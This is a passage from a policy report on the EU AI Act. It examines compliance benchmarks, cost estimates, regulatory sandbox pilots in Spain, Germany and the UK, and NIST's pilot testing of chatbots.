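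A verdict of "not fully compliant" depends on several choices by the graders as well as on the models. Suppose a model gives the same answer to 82% of questions when only the gender of the person described changes. The Act sets no minimum for this score, so the model would pass if a grader required 80% and fail if a grader required 90%. A different fairness benchmark might also rank the same models in a different order.

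The graders also have to decide which duties apply. Guldimann and colleagues combined the requirements for every category, so they tested general chatbot models against some duties that would legally apply only if someone used the model in a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool. They did this because companies build high-risk products on general models, and they marked each requirement so that users could select the relevant ones. But a model can fail the combined test without breaking any rule that applies to it.

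Some duties have no good test. Guldimann and colleagues give the example of "appropriate" explainability. Researchers lack reliable tools for explaining what a large language model does, and the Act doesn't specify how much explanation is appropriate. Guldimann and colleagues also found existing privacy tests simplistic and their results inconclusive. Their suite has no technical requirements for human agency and oversight, so a model could pass every benchmark without anyone checking whether a person can oversee it.

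These gaps are arguably more useful to a lawmaker than the scores. A low score measures a model against one team's interpretation of the law, but when competent engineers can't build a test for a duty, the duty itself may need clearer wording or a technical standard. Two teams could check how much the interpretation matters by independently turning the same article into tests and running them on the same models. If a model passed one team's tests and failed the other's, the difference would come from how the teams read the law.

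Both sets of grades are now mainly of historical interest. Stanford used a draft that the EU later changed, and developers have since released much stronger models than the 12 in COMPL-AI. Guldimann and colleagues never claimed their results had legal force. The Commission's AI Office is now responsible for officially assessing general-purpose models under the final Act.

### What official guidance has settled

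Lawmakers and the Commission have since answered several of the questions that stopped people in these exercises.

| Question | Official answer | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Does machine learning count as AI? | Yes, under guidelines from February 2025 | Yes, but the boundary for simpler software is still vague |
| Does "critical infrastructure" have an EU or a national definition? | An EU definition, in the final Act | Yes |
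| Is a tool used only for cybersecurity a safety component of critical infrastructure? | No, according to the final Act's preamble | Mostly |
| When is giving work to an employee high-risk "task allocation"? | When it is based on the employee's behaviour or personal traits | Partly, since "task" has no definition |
| Which law's definition of "safety component" applies? | The AI Act's own, under draft guidelines from May 2026 | Provisionally |

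Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner point out that the February 2025 guidelines exclude some systems because of their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and adjust their output, but don't define the term. A company may still not know whether the Act covers its simple forecasting software.

The May 2026 draft addresses the confusion over machinery law. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the Act's definition of "safety component" applies regardless of what other EU product laws say. An engineer now knows which definition to use, but still has to decide whether a particular app performs a safety function. The European Commission's examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk, which are included in the draft, should help with that decision. Employees in the decision-tree study used examples more than any other kind of help.

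These answers could still change. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. Even the final version won't be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, although national regulators will probably follow the Commission's reading.

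Employees in the decision-tree study were also unsure what counted as "direct interaction" with a person or as synthetic content, two terms that determine who has transparency duties. The Commission published guidelines on those duties on 20 July 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). The duties began to apply on 2 August, so companies had 13 days to read the guidelines and change their products.

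The Commission could check whether its guidance works by repeating the exercises. appliedAI has published its classifications, including the cases it found unclear. The Commission could add the missing facts about each system, then randomly give some lawyers and engineers the Act alone and others the Act with the guidelines. If kappa was no higher with the guidelines, the Commission would know which examples to rewrite before the high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027.

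## Estimates of what compliance will cost

The number of systems that count as high-risk also largely determines what the AI Act will cost. Many of the figures in this debate are based on a forecast in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). CEPS, a Brussels think tank, produced the study for the European Commission with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. They finished it in April 2021, the month the Commission proposed the Act, but they estimated the cost of five requirements from an earlier Commission policy paper, not the requirements as worded in the draft law.

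### The 2021 calculation

The method, called the Standard Cost Model, began in the Netherlands as a way to measure red tape. A forecaster lists the tasks a rule creates, estimates the hours each one takes, multiplies the hours by an hourly wage and adds the cost of anything the firm has to buy. The forecaster then subtracts the cost of anything firms would do anyway and multiplies the result by the number of systems covered.

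Renda and colleagues estimated that meeting the requirement on robustness and accuracy would take about 79 hours of work, which costs €2,533 at €32 an hour. They added €5,000 for outside security tests and €3,200 for a twentieth of a data scientist's time over a year, bringing the cost to €10,733. Their estimates for the other requirements were €7,764 for human oversight, €4,390 for documentation, €3,627 for information for users and €2,763 for training data. The total is €29,277 a year for a system that costs €170,000 to develop, or about 17% of the development cost.

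They then scaled the estimate up to the whole EU. Their higher market forecast put EU spending on AI at €66.3 billion in 2025, equivalent to about 390,000 systems of that price. Compliance for all of them would cost €11.4 billion. Subtracting 36% for work that firms would do anyway leaves €7.3 billion, and assuming that only 10% of systems are high-risk reduces that to €726 million.

Several of these inputs are doubtful. At a workshop where the researchers discussed their figures, most experts said €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling the wage and the cost of extra staff would raise the estimate to about €53,000 per system, or 31% of its development cost. The calculation also excludes the cost of outside lawyers and consultants.

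Renda and colleagues based the 36% deduction on assumptions, not on a count of what firms already do. They assumed that no industry could avoid more than half of the costs. They assigned the full 50% saving to the IT industry, because it uses data most intensively, and scaled the other industries down from there. The average saving was only 9% until they also assumed that the other industries would largely catch up with IT by 2025, which raised it to 36%.

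The 17% figure is also an average, so it may not fit an individual company. A simple system can cost as little as €5,000 to develop, and 17% of that pays for about 27 hours of work, which is unlikely to be enough to meet five requirements.

The draft Act required every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality-management system, a set of company-wide procedures for designing, testing and documenting products. The estimate of this separate cost came mainly from a health-software expert at Philips, who based it on medical devices and a company with 100 employees. Setting up a system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,050, including the approval of one product, and maintaining it would cost €71,400 a year, mostly for one employee's salary. Upgrading an existing system would initially cost €117,750 to €174,800. Further products would cost much less because they could share the same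 procedures.

Renda and colleagues estimated a total of €1.45 billion for the EU in 2025, assuming that an outside body would examine every high-risk system individually, for €16,800 to €23,000 each. Their total leaves out the cost of quality-management systems, which would add roughly €200 million to €300 million in the first year if 1,000 companies had to build one from scratch. But the final Act lets most providers of the high-risk uses it lists assess their own systems, so the estimate for examinations is probably too high.

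### The €31 billion claim

In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, part of the pro-industry US think tank ITIF, published a far higher estimate. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put the annual cost at €10.9 billion by 2025 and the cost to a small or medium-sized company at up to €400,000 for one high-risk system.

The CEPS researchers replied that September. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) explains that the Center had probably applied the 17% to all AI spending, when the main duties covered only high-risk systems, and had ignored what firms would do anyway. The arithmetic supports this. Adding up the 2021 study's own yearly figures for the EU, under its higher market forecast, gives these totals for 2021 to 2025:

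| Systems covered | Work firms would do anyway | Five-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| All AI systems | Counted as a cost | €31.3 billion |
| All AI systems | Subtracted | €24.2 billion |
| 10% of AI systems | Counted as a cost | €3.1 billion |
| 10% of AI systems | Subtracted | €2.4 billion |
| 10%, plus outside examination | Subtracted | €4.4 billion |

The share of systems covered accounts for nearly all of the gap. Lowering it from 100% to 10% cuts the cost by a factor of ten, while subtracting work already being done cuts it by less than a quarter.

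Mueller defended his figure to Tech Monitor, arguing that the 10% was arbitrary and that sectors making up 35% of the economy were exposed to the high-risk rules. The Commission answered that the Act covered only particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covered systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not every AI product a school buys. Even if 35% of all AI spending were high-risk, the five-year cost would be about €11 billion before subtracting any existing work, which is still less than Mueller's total.

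He was right that the 10% figure had little evidence behind it. Renda and colleagues themselves wrote that the real share was unknown. If the 18% to 58% range from appliedAI's 2023 study held for the whole market, the €2.4 billion estimate would rise to between €4.4 billion and €14 billion. CEPS was right about the Center's mistake, but its own forecast could be several times too low.

Mueller also asked why Europe needed the law if firms already did much of what it required. The Commission replied that it couldn't leave safety and fundamental rights to companies' goodwill. Both points have some merit. Work that firms would do anyway adds no cost and no protection, so a government that subtracts it from the costs should also subtract it from the benefits.

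CEPS was less convincing about the Center's €400,000 estimate. It objected that the Center had probably just added the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance, but the 2021 study adds the same two costs to get up to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees and no quality-management system. The better objection is that the Center applied this worst case to companies with up to 50 employees, for which the study's highest estimate was €319,000.

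### What companies say they spend

Estimates for individual companies also depend on the method. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, Intellera's *An analysis of the cost of compliance with the AI Act* (2022) estimated the cost for a small or medium-sized company at €301,200 under one method and about €4 million under another, which treated compliance as a fixed proportion of the value of the AI market. Help from publicly funded innovation and testing centres would reduce the lower figure to €229,444.

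Industry figures from 2025 are higher than the CEPS estimates for the years after the first. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article giving the view of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, cites the German AI Association's estimate of €300,000 a year, with more than €200,000 for certification. If this is for one company, it is about three times what the 2021 study implies for a company with one product after the first year. The figure is a prediction, because nobody had to comply with the high-risk rules in 2025, and it comes from an association that represents companies that would have to pay.

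The same article gives DIGITALEUROPE's estimate that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year. This matches the 2021 study's upper estimate for the whole world in 2025. The study's upper estimate for the EU that year was €726 million. If the number came from that study, someone has mistaken a global cost for a European one. The headline still gives the Center's €31 billion, years after CEPS explained the error.

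Interviews can show where costs arise even when they can't measure them. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief from a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, draws on 15 interviews and a workshop. Participants broadly supported the Act's aims but worried about putting it into practice. The brief recommends clearer rules and a more sector-specific approach, so that companies don't have to satisfy two overlapping laws. If companies had to do the work twice, they would lose a saving that Renda and colleagues included in their forecast. The forecast assumed that 70% of AI products would already need an assessment under another law, and that combining the two assessments would halve the costs of testing and paperwork.

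Trials could provide better figures for hours if, unlike Open Loop's 2022 forum, they had companies write the required documents.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, shows how hard it is to check a cost forecast even after a law applies. Renda and colleagues list a 2013 estimate, made five years before the law applied, that an average small or medium-sized company would spend €3,000 to €7,200 a year. A 2018 survey in Dublin reported that nine in ten such companies had spent €5,000 on preparing, which suggests the forecast was about right. But in a 2020 report by DataGrail, which sells privacy software, 74% of respondents said they had spent more than $100,000, far above the forecast. The two surveys covered different companies, and each company decided for itself which expenses to attribute to the law.

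### What the Digital Omnibus would save

When the European Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, it used similar estimates to project savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2025). The often-quoted figure of up to €5 billion by 2029, from its *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), covers a wider package that also changes data and cybersecurity law.

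The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, saying the changes were technical and left no alternatives worth comparing. Its analysis often reused the original assessment of the Act, so errors in the 2021 cost estimates could carry over into the estimated savings.

The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the Commission for counting savings without the costs that might offset them. By its account, €222.75 million a year would come from ending companies' duty to make sure that their staff understand AI. If the Commission's total is also annual, this one change accounts for between half and three quarters of it. (Eunews (2025) attributes almost the same sum to lighter documentation for smaller companies, so accounts of the breakdown differ.)

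A company saves this money only if it stops training its staff, who may then misuse the system. The Commission and national governments would also have to spend money promoting AI literacy themselves.

Another proposal would have spared companies from registering systems they considered exempt from the high-risk rules. This would have saved €100 per company, or €148,500 a year in total. That is about the cost of one or two officials, so if regulators needed even a small team to find the unregistered systems, it would cost as much as companies saved. The proposal also gave the Commission's AI Office new tasks requiring the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of them redeployed, though national authorities would have less to supervise.

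The Jacques Delors Centre points out that postponing the high-risk duties also has a cost, because companies that prepared early might have to pay again to adapt to the new rules.

### Developers of the most advanced models

Estimating compliance costs at about 17% of development costs makes little sense for the largest AI models, because a safety framework doesn't take ten times as long to write when a model takes ten times as much computing power to train. For a model that cost €1 billion to develop, this method would put compliance at €172 million a year.

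The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) more sensibly estimates the cost of the duties first and then compares it with the total investment in a general-purpose model. But its estimates cover duties in a draft article from the European Parliament, so they don't directly apply to the final Act or to the code of practice that developers can use to show compliance with the Act.

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, Rinehart (2025) drew on California's privacy rules and on regulations implementing President Biden's executive order on AI, and concluded that AI laws could cost businesses billions of dollars across the economy. This estimate is a poor guide to the cost of California's SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall on a handful of developers with revenue above $500 million.

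As a rough estimate, if a developer needed 20 additional staff to comply with SB 53, each costing $500,000 a year, compliance would cost $10 million a year, or at most 2% of the developer's revenue. The additional cost is probably lower for developers that published safety frameworks voluntarily before the law, since they already employed people to write them.

### Delay, abandoned projects and benefits

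Renda and colleagues called delayed market entry a major cost but didn't estimate it. They noted that a comparable French certificate for IT security takes about three months. If a new product would earn €20,000 a month in profit, a three-month wait would cost its developer €60,000, more than twice the highest estimate for the examination itself.

Abandoned projects are even easier to miss because they reduce total compliance costs. Some companies told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid high-risk AI altogether, and the researchers observed that this would lower the total. A rule that drove every company out of the market would appear to cost nothing, because no company would be left to comply.

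The Center for Data Innovation claimed that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Tech Monitor gives the loss as €10.9 billion, which is also the Center's estimate of annual compliance costs in 2025. This suggests that the Center treated money spent on compliance as lost investment. But some companies would raise prices or accept lower profits, while others would drop projects worth far more than the cost of complying. ITIF (2021) itself lists deterred investment among the costs that the analysis left out, which is hard to reconcile with the 20% claim.

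None of these figures shows whether the Act is worth its cost. Intellera called for a European study of the Act's benefits and its actual effects on smaller companies. Even without one, lawmakers can work out how much harm a rule would have to prevent to justify its cost. If wrongly losing a job or loan costs a person €10,000 on average, high-risk rules costing €1.45 billion a year would pay for themselves by preventing 145,000 such cases a year. Lawmakers could then consider whether the rules could plausibly prevent that many, given how many people high-risk systems assess.

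The high-risk rules don't apply yet, so no study can compare the 2021 forecast with audited costs of complying with them. The European Commission plans to evaluate the Act in 2029, according to its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). A study of sustainability rules published by the European Economic and Social Committee (2025), an EU advisory body, argues that the EU relies too heavily on advance estimates and proposes an index of the burdens that companies actually face. A similar index could track the costs of AI rules. Researchers would need to start before December 2027, while they can still observe how much of the required work companies do voluntarily.

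## Regulatory sandboxes and government pilots

A regulatory sandbox would be a good place to measure compliance costs before the high-risk duties apply, because a company there works on a real product alongside the kind of regulator that will later inspect it. Pilots in Spain, Germany and the UK have exposed several unclear rules this way, but their organisers have published much less about costs. Most of the changes that followed were to guidance rather than law.

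### From application to exit report

Suppose a start-up is developing a tool that ranks job applicants. It applies to its national sandbox, which is free for small companies. Under draft rules that the European Commission published in December 2025, only systems that aren't yet on the market qualify, according to The Regulatory Review. The start-up and the national authority then agree on a sandbox plan that sets out objectives, a timetable, methods and safeguards.

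During the supervised work that follows, the start-up might run its tool on old job applications, compare the results for men and women, and write instructions for the recruiters who will oversee it. Officials explain what they expect the AI Act to require, but they don't act as the company's lawyers. *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026), Bundesnetzagentur's final report on Germany's pilot, warns that companies often expect more help than this.

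When the sandbox ends, the authority gives the start-up an exit report and, on request, written proof of what the start-up did there. The start-up can use both as evidence that it complies with the Act. Neither is a certificate, because a sandbox may have covered only some of the requirements.

The authority can't fine the start-up for breaking the Act during the sandbox if the start-up follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The Act's requirements still apply, and the start-up must still compensate anyone its tool harms. Germany has separate "experimentation clauses" that temporarily lift a legal requirement so that someone can test an alternative.

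For high-risk systems, protection from the Act's fines matters little before December 2027, because the duties don't apply until then. After that, its value will depend on how specific the guidance is. If an official tells a company only to "ensure appropriate oversight", the company will find it hard to prove that it followed the advice.

Lessons from sandboxes pass through several bodies before they reach lawmakers. National authorities must send the Commission's AI Office annual reports on good practices, incidents and lessons learned, which the Commission can use when it considers revising the rules. Parliament and the Council would then have to agree to any change in the Act. The German organisers concluded that nobody can yet reliably judge how well these channels work. They also pointed out that the authorities running sandboxes are often at a lower level of government than the lawmakers.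 An official could easily solve one company's problem without reporting the clause that caused it.

### Spain's twelve high-risk systems

Spain created the legal basis for its sandbox in November 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act. The call for applications opened in December 2024, and the work ran from April 2025 to June 2026. The government chose 12 systems from different sectors, including a credit-scoring tool, a system that ranks applicants on the job site InfoJobs, face-recognition surveillance software and an assistant that answers Airbus workers' questions about operating instructions (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas*, 2025).

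The companies first received training on their duties, then adapted their systems and went through a simulated version of the conformity assessment that a provider must complete before selling a high-risk system. According to *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), a statement by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, the companies tested their documentation of risks, data and human oversight, as well as technical properties such as error rates and demographic bias. This process was much closer to compliance than Open Loop's online forum, where companies mostly rated the text.

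The main result was a set of 16 non-binding guides, published in December 2025. Two are introductory, 13 cover technical requirements and one is a checklist tool. Companies can use them until the EU's technical standards are ready.

AESIA wrote its *Guía práctica y ejemplos para entender el Reglamento de IA* (2025) partly to answer sandbox participants' most common questions. The guide uses examples to explain terms such as "safety component" and "substantial modification". For instance, a camera system that recognises employees' faces to record their working hours is high-risk, while one that only checks identities at the door is not. The guide also defines the "life cycle" of an AI system, which the Act does not define. The choice of terms suggests what companies found difficult, but the guide doesn't report how many misunderstood each term or whether the examples helped.

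Better evidence may already exist, because the organisers drafted the technical guides before the companies started. A list of the changes they made afterwards would show fairly directly what they learned from the sandbox.

AESIA also wanted the sandbox to assess the real impact of the Act's duties. Yet the closing statement, Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026), contains no figures for hours or money and no list of unclear requirements. It reports that 11 of the 12 systems finished but doesn't give the results of their simulated assessments. The secretary of state for AI, María González Veracruz, concluded that the sandbox had shown that innovation and regulation are compatible. The completion rate suggests that companies can get through the process with a lot of free help, but it doesn't show that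 they could afford to do so alone.

Spain's government has since approved a bill that allows more sandboxes and requires authorities responsible for fundamental rights to take part in each one. The ministry also hoped that the guides would influence European rules and standards, but the full results came too late for the 2026 amendments to the AI Act. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in May, Spain held its closing event on 12 June, and the Council gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). The guides had appeared six months earlier, but they explain how to follow the Act, so they are of limited use for deciding which parts to amend.

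### Germany's two medical cases and EUSAiR

Germany's Federal Network Agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, simulated a sandbox with the federal data protection commissioner and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse. The project began in May 2025 and lasted seven months. The organisers worked with two medical-device companies for about five of those months.

The organisers did no technical testing, because both products were at an early stage and neither company had test data that it could legally use. In practice, the pilot was an unusually thorough reading of the law with several regulators present. The organisers now recommend checking that suitable data exists before admitting a company. They also want software that is advanced enough to test but not yet finished, because a company can't easily change a finished product in response to what it learns.

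The companies were most confused about how the AI Act fits together with the EU's medical device and data protection laws. The organisers responded with a detailed roadmap. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026), it shows how the AI Act and the medical device rules work together during development. Other manufacturers face the same overlap, so the roadmap could save many of them some work. The organisers gave no figures for what the pilot cost the companies or the authorities.

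The EU has since amended Article 58 of the AI Act, which covers how sandboxes operate. The article now requires the Commission's detailed rules to cover the involvement of data protection authorities where relevant (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 58*). This is consistent with the German experience, but many people knew about the overlap with data protection law, so the amendment can't be attributed to the pilot without more evidence.

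The German report concludes that sandboxes are effective if their cases are suitable and they are used for learning rather than as a general advice service. Two cases without a technical test can't establish that, but they do show that regulators from different fields can agree on a joint reading of overlapping laws, which is useful to know before requiring companies to produce such a reading.

EUSAiR, an EU-funded project to help countries set up sandboxes, began pilots in October 2025 that had room for up to 90 AI systems from companies of any size, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*. The agency gives June 2026 as the end date, while EUSAiR gives April. Companies received expert advice and tested their systems against the EU AI Act, and the organisers wanted to use the experience to design procedures for later sandboxes.

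With dozens of companies, EUSAiR could count how often the same article of the Act caused trouble, which Germany couldn't do with only two. But 90 companies was the maximum set in advance, and fewer may have finished. The pilots' announcements don't report what was unclear, what the work cost or what guidance changed, so for now they show what the pilots were meant to achieve but not how the Act works in practice.

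### The UK's AI Airlock

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has published far more detail about its sandbox for medical AI. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) covers a pilot that ran from spring 2024 to March 2025. The UK's medical device rules already bound manufacturers, so the pilot mainly tested whether they suited AI. But one workshop, on monitoring devices after sale, used requirements that hadn't yet come into force.

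Companies tested their products in expert workshops, on computers and in hospitals, where the AI ran alongside doctors but nobody used its output to make decisions about patients. Four companies finished, and each company's tests exposed a different gap.

| Company | What it tried | What the rules left unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Philips | 4,000 artificial radiology reports written by a language model | Whether artificial data can be evidence of compliance |
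| AutoMedica | A tool that answers medical questions from official guidelines | How to manage the risk of invented or inconsistent answers |
| OncoFlow | Ways of explaining a cancer tool's suggestions | How much explanation doctors, patients and regulators need |
| Newton's Tree | A dashboard that monitors AI at two hospitals | Who has to act when the dashboard shows a problem |

Some of this would have been hard to find by reading the rules. At one hospital, the dashboard showed that clinicians were relying too much on the AI, partly because they were tired and short of time. The MHRA concluded that existing usability standards don't fully address this kind of over-reliance.

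The evidence on products does not rule out rare errors. AutoMedica's tool invented nothing in answer to 436 questions, while a baseline model invented 23 answers, and the MHRA recommended that guidance encourage the tool's method of retrieving text from trusted sources. But a tool that invents 0.7% of its answers would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test without a mistake, and it would give a hospital that asked 10,000 questions a month about 70 invented answers each month. The MHRA warned that such errors may be too rare to appear before a product goes on sale, and that fixing one kind of error can increase another.

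MHRA staff also didn't inspect the companies' technical files or test data. They justified this by saying the pilot was meant to find problems with the rules, not to approve products. That is reasonable, but an approval process might have uncovered other problems, such as documents that look complete until someone checks them against the data.

A University of Nottingham team evaluated the pilot independently, using observation, documents and 29 interview sessions with 25 people. Companies told the team that planning the tests took longer than expected and that the schedule limited how deeply they could investigate. Most considered the effort worthwhile, and one said the work was "something we need to do anyway". A cost forecast would assign no cost to work that companies would do anyway. The evaluation didn't estimate what any of the work cost, and AutoMedica ran out of time and money for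 an economic evaluation of its tool.

The interviews are good evidence about how participants experienced the sandbox. They can't show whether patients will be safer, because the rules hadn't changed when the interviews took place.

A second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, examined seven more products. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes a problem with "intended purpose", a concept that both UK device law and the EU AI Act rely on. Software that only writes up a doctor's consultation may not be a medical device, but it can become one if it starts suggesting diagnoses. The MHRA found that products based on language models can drift beyond their stated purpose when they lack active safeguards. A rule that requires only a single check of the purpose before sale would miss this drift.

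Another company, DeepX AI, asked what a manufacturer should do if its product turns out to work less well on some skin tones. The manufacturer might want to retrain the model quickly, but the change could require a new regulatory assessment. Participants discussed whether a regulator could approve a plan for such changes in advance, and how to check that helping one group of patients doesn't harm another.

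The pilot produced 40 recommendations and the second phase another 31, many of them calls for the MHRA to write guidance. A separate report has since addressed one of the pilot's recommendations, on artificial data. Much of the rest was still in development when the second phase ended. Woodnewton, the research agency that evaluated that phase, found that participants were very satisfied with the sandbox. Their most consistent complaint was that they wanted its findings turned into clearer guidance. The MHRA now has three years of funding for a third phase and calls turning findings into guidance one of its defining challenges.

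### The fintech capital study

Supporters of sandboxes often cite the finding that firms in the UK Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox for financial technology later raised more capital than comparable firms outside it.

This is decent evidence that sandboxes help firms, but the regulator chose the participants and may have picked firms that would have raised more money anyway. Being chosen may also reassure investors, regardless of what the firm learns in the sandbox. Participants in the AI Airlock likewise reported a higher public profile and more legitimacy.

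Even a large effect wouldn't show whether a safety rule works, because the study compared firms inside and outside a sandbox rather than firms that did and didn't follow a rule. It also measured money raised by companies, while a safety rule is supposed to protect other people. Suppose a lender discovered in a sandbox that it could legally skip a check on whether borrowers can afford their loans. Investors might well give it more money because its profits would rise, but its customers would be worse off. To test the rule, researchers would have to count unaffordable loans with and without the check.

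Critics cited by The Regulatory Review add that a sandbox can give a false appearance of legitimacy without addressing risks to the wider system. The capital study doesn't refute this criticism, because investors would also reward an appearance of legitimacy that was false but convincing.

### Objections and replies

The pilots have involved very few companies.

| Pilot | Applied | Admitted | Finished |
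|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 44 | 12 | 11 |
| AI Airlock, pilot | 40 | 5 | 4 |
| AI Airlock, second phase | 51 | 7 | 7 |

Together, these three admitted 24 of 135 applications, or 18%. Companies chose to apply, and organisers then chose among them. The MHRA's pilot favoured companies that already had data and somewhere to test. The German organisers recommend admitting only companies that can provide competent staff with enough time. Small firms with no compliance staff would probably find the AI Act hardest to follow, but they are the least likely to be admitted.

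The German organisers reply that they want cases that raise a new legal question, matter to other companies and can't be settled by asking a lawyer, so a sandbox isn't meant to be a representative sample. Choosing cases this way is good for finding defects in a rule, because one product is enough to show that two laws conflict, but bad for estimating how many companies have the problem or what an ordinary company would pay to solve it.

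Regulators also have limited staff. Spain appointed 40 outside experts to support 12 systems. At that ratio, 1,000 systems would need more than 3,300 experts, although Spain's presumably worked part-time. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a European Parliament research note by Marcelin, cites an August 2025 count in which Spain had the only working sandbox in the EU and 16 countries hadn't announced any plans. Spain's was still the only one in May 2026, when negotiators agreed to give countries another year to set one up.

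Regulators can partly make up for this by publishing what they learn, as Germany did with its roadmap, so that other companies don't need a place in a sandbox. They could also share tools. *The Sandbox Configurator* (2025) proposes software that lets sandboxes pick tests from a common library and track the results. Common tests would save work and make results from different countries comparable.

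Secrecy is harder to deal with, because companies won't show a regulator their unfinished products without it. Spain's Ministerio para la Transformación Digital guaranteed confidentiality to applicants, and the German report allows an exit report to be published only with the company's consent. A company whose product failed badly has a reason to refuse, so the published reports could make the rules look easier to follow than they are. The German organisers also ask, without answering, how officials can use what they learned from one company to advise its competitors.

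The think tank CIPL (2025) recommends protecting commercially sensitive information while publishing exit reports or summaries. The MHRA has shown this is possible by naming the participating companies and describing the weaknesses of their tests. Even a sandbox that must keep individual results secret could publish how many participants struggled with each article and how many hours they spent on it.

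Marcelin also warns that national sandboxes will have unequal resources and that companies may pick the least demanding one. The European Commission's *Article 58* is meant to prevent this by requiring the Commission to set common rules on who can take part, how they apply and leave, and what the plan and exit report involve. The Commission published a draft in December 2025 but hadn't adopted a final version when Marcelin wrote, so countries had to design their sandboxes without one. Hidalgo (2026) argues for a common European structure in *Qué es un 'sandbox', la infraestructura que Europa necesita*. He works for Adigital, a Spanish digital industry association whose members would benefit from easier market access, but he says sandboxes should give companies more support without relaxing the rules.

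On 4 December 2026, EU member states agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes, both for AI and for other fields. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that countries should set clear conditions on eligibility, liability, confidential information and how a product reaches the market after testing. They should also have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm, and make it easier to run sandboxes across borders. The principles are a recommendation, which Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) described as non-binding when the Commission proposed it in September. A country can therefore ignore them if it wants to attract companies with a lenient sandbox.

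The most promising parts for testing rules are the guidance on collecting and analysing results and the call for joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes. If every sandbox recorded which clause stopped a company, how long the company took to get past it and whether the regulator's answer resolved the problem, the Commission could combine the results of many small pilots. Recording only how many start-ups the sandboxes helped and how much money those start-ups raised would repeat the fintech study in 27 countries without showing whether the rules work.

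## Trial runs of AI model evaluation

Sandboxes mostly deal with products built for one purpose, such as ranking job applicants. For the most advanced general-purpose models, a lawmaker may want a broader rule, such as "test the model for dangerous capabilities before release". That rule works only if different testers get comparable results. If one laboratory concludes that a model can help an amateur break into a computer network and another concludes that it can't, a developer can obey the law by hiring the second laboratory.

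A pilot of an evaluation rule has to show that testers agree on what to measure and get about the same result when they repeat a test. Testers also need access to more than the public version of a model, because with that alone they can't easily tell whether the model is unable to write malicious software or merely refuses to. Someone must decide in advance which results would delay a release or require extra safeguards, and testers must be able to report a bad result without losing access to the next model.

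Even an honestly run test can give different results by chance. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards when a model solves at least half of 40 hacking tasks, and one model can solve 45% of all tasks of that kind. On a random selection of 40, it would reach the threshold about a third of the time. With 400 tasks, that would fall to about 2.5%, but someone would have to write and check them.

### Testing the same chatbot in three ways

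Five organisations submitted seven chatbot applications to a pilot of NIST's evaluation programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. The chatbots had to plan trips, plan meals or discuss TV series without giving away the plot. These tasks stood in for more serious ones. A plot twist, for example, represented private or dangerous information.

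NIST tested the chatbots with fixed lists of prompts, with people who tried to make them break their rules, and with people who used them normally. Seven annotators then judged 508 conversations. NIST (2025) combined the annotators' answers with the testers' questionnaires into a risk score out of 10, where higher means riskier. It published three examples. The last row of the table is a simple average, added here for comparison.

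| | Trip planner | TV chatbot | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| People trying to break the rules | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| People using it normally | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| NIST's overall score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Average of the three tests | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application and task. But the differences within each column are a problem for anyone writing a rule. The type of test that found the most risk varied by application, so a developer allowed to choose the test could get a better score. The outcome also depends on how the results are combined. NIST's overall score matches the worst of the three results, and a regulator with a limit of 5 would reject the meal planner under that method but pass it if the results were averaged. The meal planner's score of 6.30 came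 from only eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July.

When annotators first gave a definite answer on whether a chatbot had broken its rules, they said yes 29% of the time. In a smaller set of "calibrated" judgements, the figure was 18%. Calibration normally means graders agree on how to apply a question, which may explain much of the drop, but the two sets also differ in size and may not cover the same conversations.

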